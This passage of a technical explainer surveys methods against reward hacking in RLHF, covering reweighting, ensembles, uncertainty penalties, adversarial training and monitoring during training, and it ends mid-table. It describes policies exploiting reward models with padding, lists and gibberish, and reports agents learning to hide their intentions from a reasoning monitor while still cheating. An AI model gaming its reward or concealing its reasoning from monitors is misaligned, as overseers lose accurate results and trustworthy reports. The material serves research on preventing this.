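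Wolf and colleagues blame falling entropy, meaning the policy's responses had become less varied. If nearly all responses share the same fault, reinforcement learning has few better ones to reinforce, however accurate the reward model is.

The compromise was to start each round between the previous round's starting point and its end point, by averaging the parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{new start}} = (1 - \eta)\,\theta_{\text{old start}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

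Setting η to 1 continues from the trained policy, and a smaller value undoes part of the last round. Policies trained this way improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but they still performed worse than those that restarted. Averaging also did not recover the seeds that had overoptimised most severely. Restarting is the safest choice in these results, but every round must then repeat the improvement of the one before, which limits how much a policy can improve.

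Repeated rounds are also not guaranteed to converge. Ideally, they would end with a reward model that stays the same when the team optimises a policy against it, collects comparisons of that policy and retrains. Wolf and colleagues relate this to a known theorem about models that change the data they later train on. Repeated retraining converges to such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. PPO generally violates this condition, because a slight change in the reward can produce a very different policy. The same sensitivity made results fluctuate between rounds in some of the control tasks described earlier.

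The experiment used small models and a perfectly consistent simulated labeller. Repeated feedback narrowed the gap when every judgement was right, but real annotators make mistakes that could accumulate over rounds.

### Reweighting old comparisons

New comparisons cost money and time, so Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old ones and give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. Write π₀ for the policy that wrote the judged responses and π for the current policy. The weight of a comparison between responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x is

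$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1|x)\,\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_0(y_1|x)\,\pi_0(y_2|x)}$$

and the reward model's loss becomes

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} w \,\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

The numerator is the probability that the current policy would write both responses, and the denominator is the probability that the original policy would. Statisticians call this importance weighting. On average, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on fresh comparisons from the current policy, but computing it requires no new samples or labels.

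In the length example, long answers are now nine times as likely as before and short ones a ninth as likely. A pair of long answers gets a weight of 81, a mixed pair gets 1, and a pair of short answers gets 1/81. The long pairs were 1% of the data but carry 81% of the total weight, and the fitted model correctly penalises length.

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model in this way after every 100,000 responses. They also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, since the reweighted model should be most accurate near the latest policy. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward network of only four hidden units, three rounds produced a policy close to the best possible one, while ordinary PPO stopped improving early.

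An 8-billion-parameter gold model both labelled the data and evaluated the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to a reference answer. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

| Policy and task | DPO | PPO | Reweighting, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
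| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three runs and the others are single runs. The 6.9B experiment used GRPO, a relative of PPO. The gains were large for summaries and small for chat. When GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4%. In a longer run, the fourth round raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and the fifth raised it only to 74.9%. Retraining added about 19% to the total training time.

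It is less clear how much of this comes from the weights. In a single-run comparison on summaries, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving only the KL penalty's reference point, while keeping the original reward model, reached 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. ProRL, another method published in 2025, resets the reference in the same way, and the gradient regularisation study described earlier also found such resets helpful. Weakening PPO's penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

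The weights in these experiments were also nearly equal, because the team raised each one to the power of 0.001. Raw weights vary too much to use. With this power, a pair that is now e²⁰⁰ times less likely under the current policy still has a weight of 0.82. Powers up to 0.03, which make the weights much more unequal, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend. PPO's win rate in the same test was 64.4%. The team did not retrain the reward model with exactly equal weights in any of these runs, which would have isolated the effect of reweighting.

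*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a bigger gain from adding the correction to another reinforcement learning algorithm. On summaries with Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 21.0% to 57.6%, though only one run used the correction. The paper's own method, which changes only the policy-optimisation step, reached 60.0% alone and 62.3% when combined with the correction. The paper describes the correction as retraining on responses from the current policy, whereas the original method uses no new responses, so the paper may not have tested the same procedure as the original work.

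#### Where reweighting cannot help

Reweighting can only change how much each existing comparison counts. A language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so the formula is always defined, but if no judged pair contains a padded answer, reweighting cannot supply the missing judgement. With few relevant pairs, the estimate becomes unreliable. In the length example, about 100 of the 10,000 comparisons are pairs of long answers, and they carry 81% of the weight. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so if that weight is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires roughly 100 times as many comparisons.

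Reweighting also does not resolve underspecification. Reward models A and B, from the earlier example in which quality always equalled length, make identical predictions on every recorded comparison, so their weighted losses are identical whatever the weights. Reweighting helps when a reward model is too simple to fit all the data at once. Correcting a model that fits all the data for the wrong reason requires a new comparison.

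The formula also requires the probability of each judged response under the policy that generated it. Developers know this probability if the responses came from their own starting policy, but usually not if the responses came from people or another company's model.

Generating labels automatically for new samples was no better as a way to reduce the number of judgements needed. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented a method that groups the current policy's answers by meaning and treats an answer from the largest group as preferred to one from outside it. On summaries, it did worse than ordinary PPO with both models they tried, at 57.1% against 62.9% and 72.8% against 80.5%. Answers that the policy gives often are not necessarily good, especially when it has begun to exploit its reward model.

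### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the separate reward model, but the same problem arises. Under the usual penalised objective, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + c(x)$$

where c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Any policy can therefore be read as an implicit reward model, which scores a response by how much more likely it has become. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels c(x) and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

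$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

As with an explicit reward model, the DPO loss includes only recorded responses. Suppose β = 0.1 and training halves the probability of the preferred response while cutting the rejected one's to a tenth of its starting value. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first rises from 50% to 54%, so the loss falls even though both responses have become less likely. The lost probability must go to other responses, possibly ones nobody has compared. Ordinary DPO never samples from the policy during training, so it would not detect that those responses are bad.

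The mismatch often exists from the start. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, point out that developers usually collect the comparisons for such methods before training and never update them, and that the responses often come from a language model other than the one being trained. In the summarisation experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, DPO got worse when it trained on more than 100,000 samples, though it had an advantage over PPO when labelled data was scarce.

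Weighted Preference Optimization, a 2024 method, also reweights comparisons, multiplying each one's loss by the probability that the current policy would write the two responses. Ackermann and colleagues show that this adjustment is correct only if the original policy was equally likely to write every response, because the formula omits the original policy's probabilities. In their tests, the method beat DPO in three of four summarisation settings, by at most 3.3 percentage points, and did worse in both chat settings.

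*The Importance of Online Data* compares DPO and PPO theoretically, under different assumptions about how much the starting policy's responses overlap with the trained policy's. It also proposes a method and reports that this brings DPO's results closer to PPO's.

Developers can also run DPO in rounds. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, went through several rounds of sampling and selecting responses, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. RLHF Workflow, a public recipe from the same year, samples new pairs of responses from the latest policy and has an existing reward model label them. The training data therefore matches the current policy, but if the reward model overrates padded answers, its labels will favour them in every round.

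## Using uncertainty to choose queries or avoid risk

A reward model scores every response, even one unlike any in its training data. If developers could tell which scores were unreliable, they could steer the policy away from those responses or ask people to judge them. The usual way to estimate reliability is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. The models should agree when the training comparisons are sufficient to determine how good a response is. When the comparisons are insufficient, each model's score depends partly on chance, such as its random starting values and the order of its training data, so the models often disagree.

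Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same question.

| Answer | True reward | Scores from the five models | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Padded | −2 | 6, 5, 4, 1, −1 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Unusual but excellent | 4 | 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It is tiny for the ordinary answer and large for the other two. It doesn't show whether those two are better or worse than their mean scores indicate.

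Developers can respond to the disagreement by lowering the scores of uncertain answers, which steers the policy away from the padded answer but also from the excellent one. Or they can ask people to judge the uncertain answers. This takes time, but the reward model then learns to score the padded answer lower and the excellent one higher.

### Lowering uncertain scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k from k reward models. One subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, and the other takes the lowest score:

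$$r_{\text{mean–variance}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i$$

Here r̄ is the mean score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, the penalised scores of the ordinary, padded and excellent answers are 1.99, −0.4 and 1.4. Their lowest scores from any member are 1.8, −1 and 1. Both rules rank the ordinary answer first, while the plain mean ranks it last. The worst-member rule blocks an exploit as long as one member scores it correctly.

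Such rules need the members' scores to be on a common scale, but training on comparisons alone does not set one. If one member's scores for a prompt were all 10 points lower than the others', that member would always give the lowest score, and the ensemble would be no better than that single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

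Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of the earlier overoptimisation experiments. A 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained five reward models on these comparisons with different random seeds, then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They repeated the experiment with a quarter of the comparisons reversed, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. The main results are for reward models with 44 million parameters.

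With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, even at n = 12,500. The plain mean also avoided it when the labels were correct, but not when they were noisy. Using an ensemble raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model with correct labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. (The abstract gives 70%.)

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of β = 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which considerably reduced the final gold score.

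The team also tracked disagreement between members during training. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on their mean score, but only to about 1.2 times under the mean-minus-variance rule. Policies trained on the mean had moved towards responses that some members overrated, which the variance penalty is meant to discourage.

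Ensembles of four or five members worked about equally well, and ensembles of three were noticeably worse. The benefit remained with more data or larger reward models, so an ensemble can add to the gains from both. But all of the feedback was offline, and Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles help as much when people keep judging the current policy.

Running five large reward models on every response takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes lighter ensembles whose members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers or in small sets of added weights. In one comparison it cites, the added weights protected better against reward hacking than separate final layers did. Another option is to average the members' parameters into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one reward model but leaves no disagreement between members to measure.

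### Errors that ensemble members share

Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between models. In the earlier best-of-16 example, where error had the same variance as true reward, the winner's expected true reward was 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model. Averaging five models with independent errors would raise it to 1.61. If half of each model's error variance came from an error common to all of them, five models would reach only 1.40, and no number of models could exceed 1.44. Disagreement between the models would not reflect the shared error.

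Eisenstein and colleagues at Google compared ensembles of separately pretrained reward models with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, also with different seeds.

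On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models pretrained separately ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same top-ranked responses, so their agreement was weaker evidence of quality.

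Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately. In best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, a separately pretrained ensemble chose summaries that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single model. An even larger reward model, trained on the same human comparisons, judged which summaries were better.

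After reinforcement learning, the larger reward model sometimes gave the policy lower scores even though the training reward had risen. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. The team found more reward hacking when they used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the comparisons, as the judge, probably because the larger reward model had learned some of the same errors as the smaller ones. In these experiments, taking the plain mean of the ensemble members' scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, and using the lowest score was generally worse.

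The team then looked for exploits that ensembles had not prevented, and found five.

- The policy trained to be a helpful assistant wrote about half its answers as lists. Only about 8% of responses in the human data were lists, and they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Policies trained on three of the five individual members showed the same change.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, but the policies went far beyond anything in the data.
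- Summaries of news articles trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contain a mistake but also less informative.

In the numerical example, suppose that an answer needlessly broken into a list has a true reward of 1, and the five models score it at 4.2, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8. The variance of these scores is 0.02, the same as for the ordinary answer, so the mean-minus-variance rule scores the list 2 points higher than the ordinary answer for any value of λ. The worst-member rule also ranks the list higher.

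Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Members that learn from the same comparisons with the same kind of network are prone to this, because a misleading feature that is easy for one to learn is easy for the others too.

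Eisenstein and colleagues report less favourable results than Coste and colleagues, perhaps partly because their labels came from a different source. Coste and colleagues used a gold model, so the same network produced both the training labels and the final scores. If that model overrated lists, a policy that wrote more of them would appear to have improved. Eisenstein and colleagues could detect this kind of error because they used human comparisons and examined what the policies wrote.

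### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Uncertainty can also be estimated with a single reward model and a second network that detects unfamiliar responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply this idea to best-of-n sampling. When a reward model processes a response, each of its layers produces a list of numbers representing the text. The team trains a small predictor network to reproduce the numbers from one layer, using typical responses from the language model. The predictor should be accurate on similar responses and less accurate on unusual ones, so its error serves as a penalty:

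$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

T(x, y) is the reward model's internal representation of the prompt and response, and P(x, y) is the predictor's approximation of it. Training the predictor requires no human judgements.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a small open reward model. The team trained the predictor on answers to school-level mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They tested it on new GSM8K problems and on two harder sets, MATH-500 and the non-mathematical BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each answer was chosen from 512 responses.

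| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the reward model's accuracy had peaked at 79.3% with fewer responses before falling to 71.5%. Adding the penalty prevented most of this fall. (The paper reports gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, which are relative changes rather than percentage points, and the larger one compares the combined method's best result with the reward model's result at 512.)

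Most of the benefit came from choosing typical answers. On GSM8K, the penalty alone did nearly as well as the penalty and reward model combined, and on the harder problems it did better. The method therefore limits the damage from a bad reward model, but these results don't show that it uses the reward model well.

In a problem about loads of laundry, the reward model ranked first, out of 1,000 responses, a long answer that was wrong and ignored the instruction on how to present the final number. With the penalty, that answer fell to 996th. In another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Some of the gain may come from the penalty favouring the usual format, which would matter less in open-ended writing.

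Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately but led to worse choices, apparently because they were also accurate on unfamiliar responses. The choice of representation also mattered. When a random network replaced the reward model's layer, the best accuracy at 512 responses was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method in the same test.

This result is more encouraging than Tien and colleagues' robot experiment, in which a policy learned to exploit a classifier that penalised unfamiliar behaviour. But Yu and colleagues tested their penalty only with best-of-n sampling. A policy trained against the penalty would be more likely to exploit the predictor's errors. The penalty would also probably miss an exploit built from familiar parts, such as the overused lists, since ordinary responses already contain some lists.

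### Whether uncertainty indicates low quality

All these penalties assume that uncertain scores tend to be too high. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states a version of this assumption, that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. This bound fails for errors the models share, which can be large when measured uncertainty is low. Even where it holds, it limits the size of the error but doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low. The excellent answer in the example had a large error because the models underrated it.

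Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested the link between uncertainty and quality. They trained two reward models with different seeds and correlated the gap between their scores with the score from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, the correlation was −0.05, so the gap barely predicted quality. On responses from another policy trained to make the two models disagree, the correlation was −0.70.

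Small differences in uncertainty are therefore mostly noise, but extreme disagreement often indicates a bad response. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that subtracting uncertainty from every score during policy training is not ideal, and that uncertainty is more useful for finding exploits to add to the training data.

### Choosing what people judge

People can judge only a tiny fraction of what a policy does, so the choice of queries determines which errors they can correct.

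| Queries | Errors they tend to find | Errors they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples of current behaviour | Errors on common behaviour | Rare exploits |
| Behaviour with the highest disagreement | Errors that only some reward models make | Errors that all the reward models share |
| Behaviour with the highest predicted reward | Overrated behaviour, including shared errors | Underrated behaviour |
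| Behaviour synthesised before the policy produces it | Errors in situations the policy has not reached | Errors in situations the software cannot simulate or people cannot judge |

Asking people to label the pairs that reward models disagree about seems the obvious way to reduce the number of labels needed. Christiano and colleagues trained each reward model in an ensemble on a different random sample of the comparisons. They then drew many pairs of clips, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and asked people to compare the pairs for which the predictions varied most.

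Suppose all five members of an ensemble give the first clip of a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. They agree, so the variance is zero, and the two clips are probably about equally good. If they instead predict 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5%, the mean is still 50% but the variance is 0.145. A person's answer to this pair will contradict at least two members, so it should be more useful for training the ensemble.

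In some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement produced a worse policy than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues describe the method as a crude approximation and would have preferred to rank queries by the expected value of the information, meaning how much an answer should improve the policy. Ibarz and colleagues later found that disagreement did no better than random selection in their Atari experiments.

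One explanation is that reward models can disagree in ways that don't affect what the policy should do. If two models disagree about which of two terrible moves in a game is worse, a person's answer will refine their scores but leave the best move unchanged. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and proposes a way to choose queries that matter more for the policy.

Their method trains a value function for each reward model. A value function estimates the total future reward from a situation, so it reflects the consequences of an action as well as its immediate reward. For two recorded stretches of behaviour, τ₁ and τ₂, and value functions V_i and V_j, the method looks for the pair with the largest value of

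$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2))\,\big|$$

If V_i gives τ₁ a value of 10 and τ₂ a value of 4, and V_j gives them 5 and 9, then V_i is 5 higher than V_j on τ₁ and 5 lower on τ₂, so the result is |5 − (−5)| = 10. The two value functions disagree strongly about which behaviour is better, and a person can settle this by comparing the two behaviours. If V_j instead gave them 5 and −1, it would be 5 lower than V_i on both, and the result would be zero. The two functions would agree on how much better τ₁ is, so a comparison would be less useful.

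Yang and colleagues report strong performance on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten queries. Their method also uses uncertainty to limit risk, giving less weight to future rewards where the value functions disagree most. However, the queries come from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so they cannot cover an exploit that appears only after the policy changes.

In 2022, Gleave and Irving also got negative results when they used ensemble disagreement to choose informative comparisons for a language reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues report that Gleave and Irving suspected the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. If so, shared errors limit the choice of queries as well as cautious scoring, because members that make the same mistake will not disagree about it.

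Asking about the clips with the highest predicted reward can find an exploit even when all five reward models agree on its score, because the method selects clips by score rather than by disagreement. If an exploit makes up 1% of the latest behaviour, a random pair of clips has about a 2% chance of containing one clip of the exploit and one of ordinary behaviour. If the exploit also has the highest score, pairing the highest-scoring clip with a random one raises that chance to 99%.

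Singh and colleagues used queries of this kind on physical robots. The approach is less suited to finding good responses that the reward model has underrated, because these would rarely rank at the top. Once the reward model is accurate, many queries will only confirm that the behaviour it rates highly is good.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that implements Leike and colleagues' suggestion of using feedback on hypothetical behaviour.

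1. The software records random behaviour in the environment and learns a model that predicts what each action will do.
2. It uses this model to construct hypothetical sequences of behaviour for the user to judge.
3. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the software retrains an ensemble of four reward models.
4. After enough rounds, the software uses the finished reward model to plan the actions of a real policy.

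To construct a sequence τ, the software searches for the one that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

J estimates how useful the query will be, and p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under the learned model of the environment. A larger λ makes the queries more realistic, while a small λ can make them more informative but may leave the user unable to make sense of them.

The algorithm uses four versions of J, each of which produces a different type of query.

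- **Highest disagreement** finds situations that the reward models classify differently, such as the edge of a dangerous area.
- **Highest predicted reward** finds behaviour that the reward model may be overrating.
- **Lowest predicted reward** produces examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary data may lack.
- **Greatest novelty** finds behaviour far from anything the user has labelled.

In a simple navigation task, the policy had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The initial demonstrations started in the lower left of a square and ended at the goal, further up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated from these and predicted even higher reward past the goal in the same direction, so the first queries with the highest predicted reward showed the upper right corner. The user labelled it neutral, which corrected the error before any policy had exploited it.

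The team then tested the policies from a new starting point near the trap. The reward model trained on hypothetical behaviour recognised every unsafe state, and its policy never entered the trap. Reward models trained on real behaviour from the original starting point recognised none, and their policies failed 75% of the time. The test favoured the hypothetical queries, since real behaviour from there rarely got near the trap, while a hypothetical query could place the policy anywhere in the square.

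The researchers removed one type of query at a time to see what each contributed. In the navigation task, only removing the disagreement queries worsened the results. In a car-racing game, removing the lowest-reward queries hurt most, because they supplied examples of driving off the road. In a task of recognising handwritten digits, novelty queries helped at first but later became repetitive. Disagreement was therefore more useful here than in the Atari games, perhaps because the software could construct ambiguous cases instead of waiting for the policy to produce them.

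When the training and test situations were the same, hypothetical queries did no better than queries about real behaviour on the navigation and digit tasks, and sometimes did worse. They still helped in the car-racing game, mainly because real driving gave little variety and few unsafe examples.

All the users were simulated and labelled every query correctly. Real people might struggle with the stranger queries, and in the racing game the team had to restrict the search to realistic sequences to make the queries comprehensible. The method also depends on an accurate model of the environment. Learning one by acting randomly can lead to unsafe states, although Reddy and colleagues point out that developers could reuse the model for many tasks or train it on safe demonstrations instead.

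### Adversarial training of reward models

A language model can write a hypothetical response without any model of an environment, so the main difficulty is finding responses that expose errors. Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, train a separate policy to do this. It looks for responses that the target reward model, R₁, scores highly and a second reward model, R₂, scores very low. Its reward is

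$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

as long as R₁ scores the response above the starting policy's average for that prompt. Otherwise, the adversarial policy gets a much lower reward.

The team sets λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from R₂ counts for far more than a high score from R₁. With λ = 10, an ordinary answer that scores 0.5 from R₁ and 0.4 from R₂ earns −3.5, while a suspected exploit that scores 1 and −3 earns 31. If the two models had equal weight, the adversarial policy could earn a high reward with good answers that R₁ scored even higher than R₂ did. In the gold-model experiment, equal weighting cut the search's success rate from 93% to 16%.

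The suspected exploits become training data in four steps.

1. The software keeps responses that R₁ scores above average and on which the two models disagree far more than usual (at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses).
2. It pairs each one with an ordinary response that R₁ scores above average, and labels the ordinary response as preferred.
3. The team adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons and trains a new reward model from scratch.
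4. They repeat the search on the new reward model. After two rounds, it no longer found successful exploits.

The team also ran the search on three large reward models that scored well on RewardBench. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. The exploits for one model mostly did not work on the others, so a list of one model's exploits would be of limited use in repairing another.

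Nobody checks the automatic labels before training, so their accuracy matters. Four human annotators judged 50 of the pairs for each reward model. They agreed that the suspected exploit was worse in all the pairs for one model, but in only 83% and 79% for the other two. People could instead judge the pairs before training. This would take a thousand comparisons, a modest number for reward modelling, and the search would then be another way of choosing queries.

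Adversarial training mainly delayed exploitation. With human preference data, large language models judged policies trained on the adversarially trained reward model to be better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. Training was also more stable than with an ensemble, whether the reward was the ensemble's mean score or the mean minus the standard deviation. In the gold-model experiment, the highest gold score improved only slightly, but the score fell much less as training continued.

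The reward model's score on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark hardly reflected the change. A method that needs fewer resources was also fairly effective. It adds comparisons with responses written for other prompts, which teaches the reward model to penalise irrelevant text. Adversarial training remained more stable, and developers could combine the two methods.

The whole procedure used about three times as much computing time as ordinary RLHF (672 GPU-hours compared with 224). Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the exploits were too similar.

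The search also depends on R₂ correctly scoring the responses that R₁ gets wrong. It can find the padded answer from the numerical example if one model scores it at 6 and the other at −1, but not the needless list, which all five models score at about 4. A second reward model with different pretraining or different human data would probably share fewer errors with the target. But if both models overrate a response, the adversarial policy is not rewarded for writing it, so the response will not enter the new training data.

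## Finding and penalising exploits while training runs

Adversarial training uses a separate policy to search for exploits. Developers can instead monitor the main policy as it trains and respond to the exploits it finds. To do this, they need evidence besides the reward model's score, because the score rises both when the policy improves and when it exploits the reward model's errors.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained two policies for mental-health counselling and two for story writing. On both tasks, the policy with the higher reward-model score late in training did worse on an outside benchmark.

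### Signs of exploitation

Human ratings of the policy's latest responses are the most direct check, but they are too slow and expensive to repeat throughout a run. A benchmark with its own prompts and scoring is cheaper. If the benchmark score falls while the reward model's score rises, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model. For open-ended tasks, however, the benchmark's judge is usually a language model, which also makes errors. A second reward model that is not used to train the policy can also reveal exploitation, as long as it does not share the first one's errors.

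Developers also track KL divergence, which grows whether the policy is improving or exploiting the reward model. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy can adopt a simple trick, such as a flattering tone, with little effect on the total KL. If the share of replies that open with a particular stock word rises from 1% to 60% and nothing else changes, the KL is about 2.1. By the standard formula, choosing the best of 21 responses with a perfect reward model gives the same figure.

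Some methods in the survey test the reward model directly. Evaluator Stress Tests make controlled changes to the policy's responses during training, some to the formatting and some to the content. If the score depends more on formatting than on whether the content makes sense, recent gains in score are suspect.

Other methods use a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a response. The Cluster Separation Index flags responses whose internal representations are extreme outliers. Another method tracks the size of the activations in the policy's final layer. Miao and colleagues found that this size drops sharply as reward hacking sets in. They interpret the drop as a sign that the policy's responses no longer depend on the user's request and instead follow a high-scoring template. This check needs no extra network, so running it continuously takes little compute.

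Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also found that a policy's internal states differ between responses that exploit the reward model and responses that do not. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted the policy's responses by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight that did not, then compared the policy's final-layer states. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting responses and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. Because they had already labelled the responses, this does not show that a detector could recognise a new kind of exploit.

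Using a warning sign in training can also make it less reliable. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a language model was good at detecting reward hacking from coding agents' written reasoning. When training also penalised what the monitor flagged, agents could learn to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and still cheat.

### Penalties written during training

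Dynalize, a method from Baldo and colleagues, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties for exploits as they appear. One language model, the proposer, describes the exploits, and a smaller one, the judge, checks every response for them.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores all 512. Training reinforces responses that score above the average for their prompt and discourages the others.
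2. Every five steps, the proposer reads 32 of these responses, two from each of 16 prompts. It also sees their scores, whether each was above or below average, and the penalties already in force.
3. The proposer looks for a fault that the higher-scoring responses share and writes a short description that someone could check on a single response. The software keeps the description only if the fault appears under at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it.
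4. The judge checks every new response against all the active penalties.
5. The software drops a penalty once the sampled responses in a step no longer trigger it.

The proposer works in the background, so training does not stop to wait for it. At step t, the reward for response y to prompt x is

$$\text{reward}_t = r(x,y) - \lambda\, n_t(x,y)$$

Here r is the reward model's score, and n_t is the number of active penalties that the judge finds the response triggers. The experiments set λ to 0.5, so one penalty cancels the gain from an exploit that the reward model overrates by up to 0.5. An exploit overrated by more than that still raises the reward unless it triggers several penalties. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring response a 62% chance of being preferred.

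Like a human comparison, a penalty works only while the policy's behaviour varies. If all 16 responses to a prompt share a fault, the penalty lowers each reward and their average by 0.5, so training reinforces the same responses as before. Catching exploits early is therefore important, but the proposer's small sample makes this difficult. If 1% of responses contain an exploit, the sample has only about a 4% chance of including it under two different prompts. If 20% do, the chance is 99%.

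### Results for counselling and stories

In the counselling task, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. In the MindEval benchmark, the policy counsels 50 simulated patients, and a language model rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. For stories, the team used a public reward model trained on human preferences. The benchmark for this task scores creative writing from 0 to 100. Both policies started from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and were trained for 200 steps.

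| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average late in training | Score at step 200 | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
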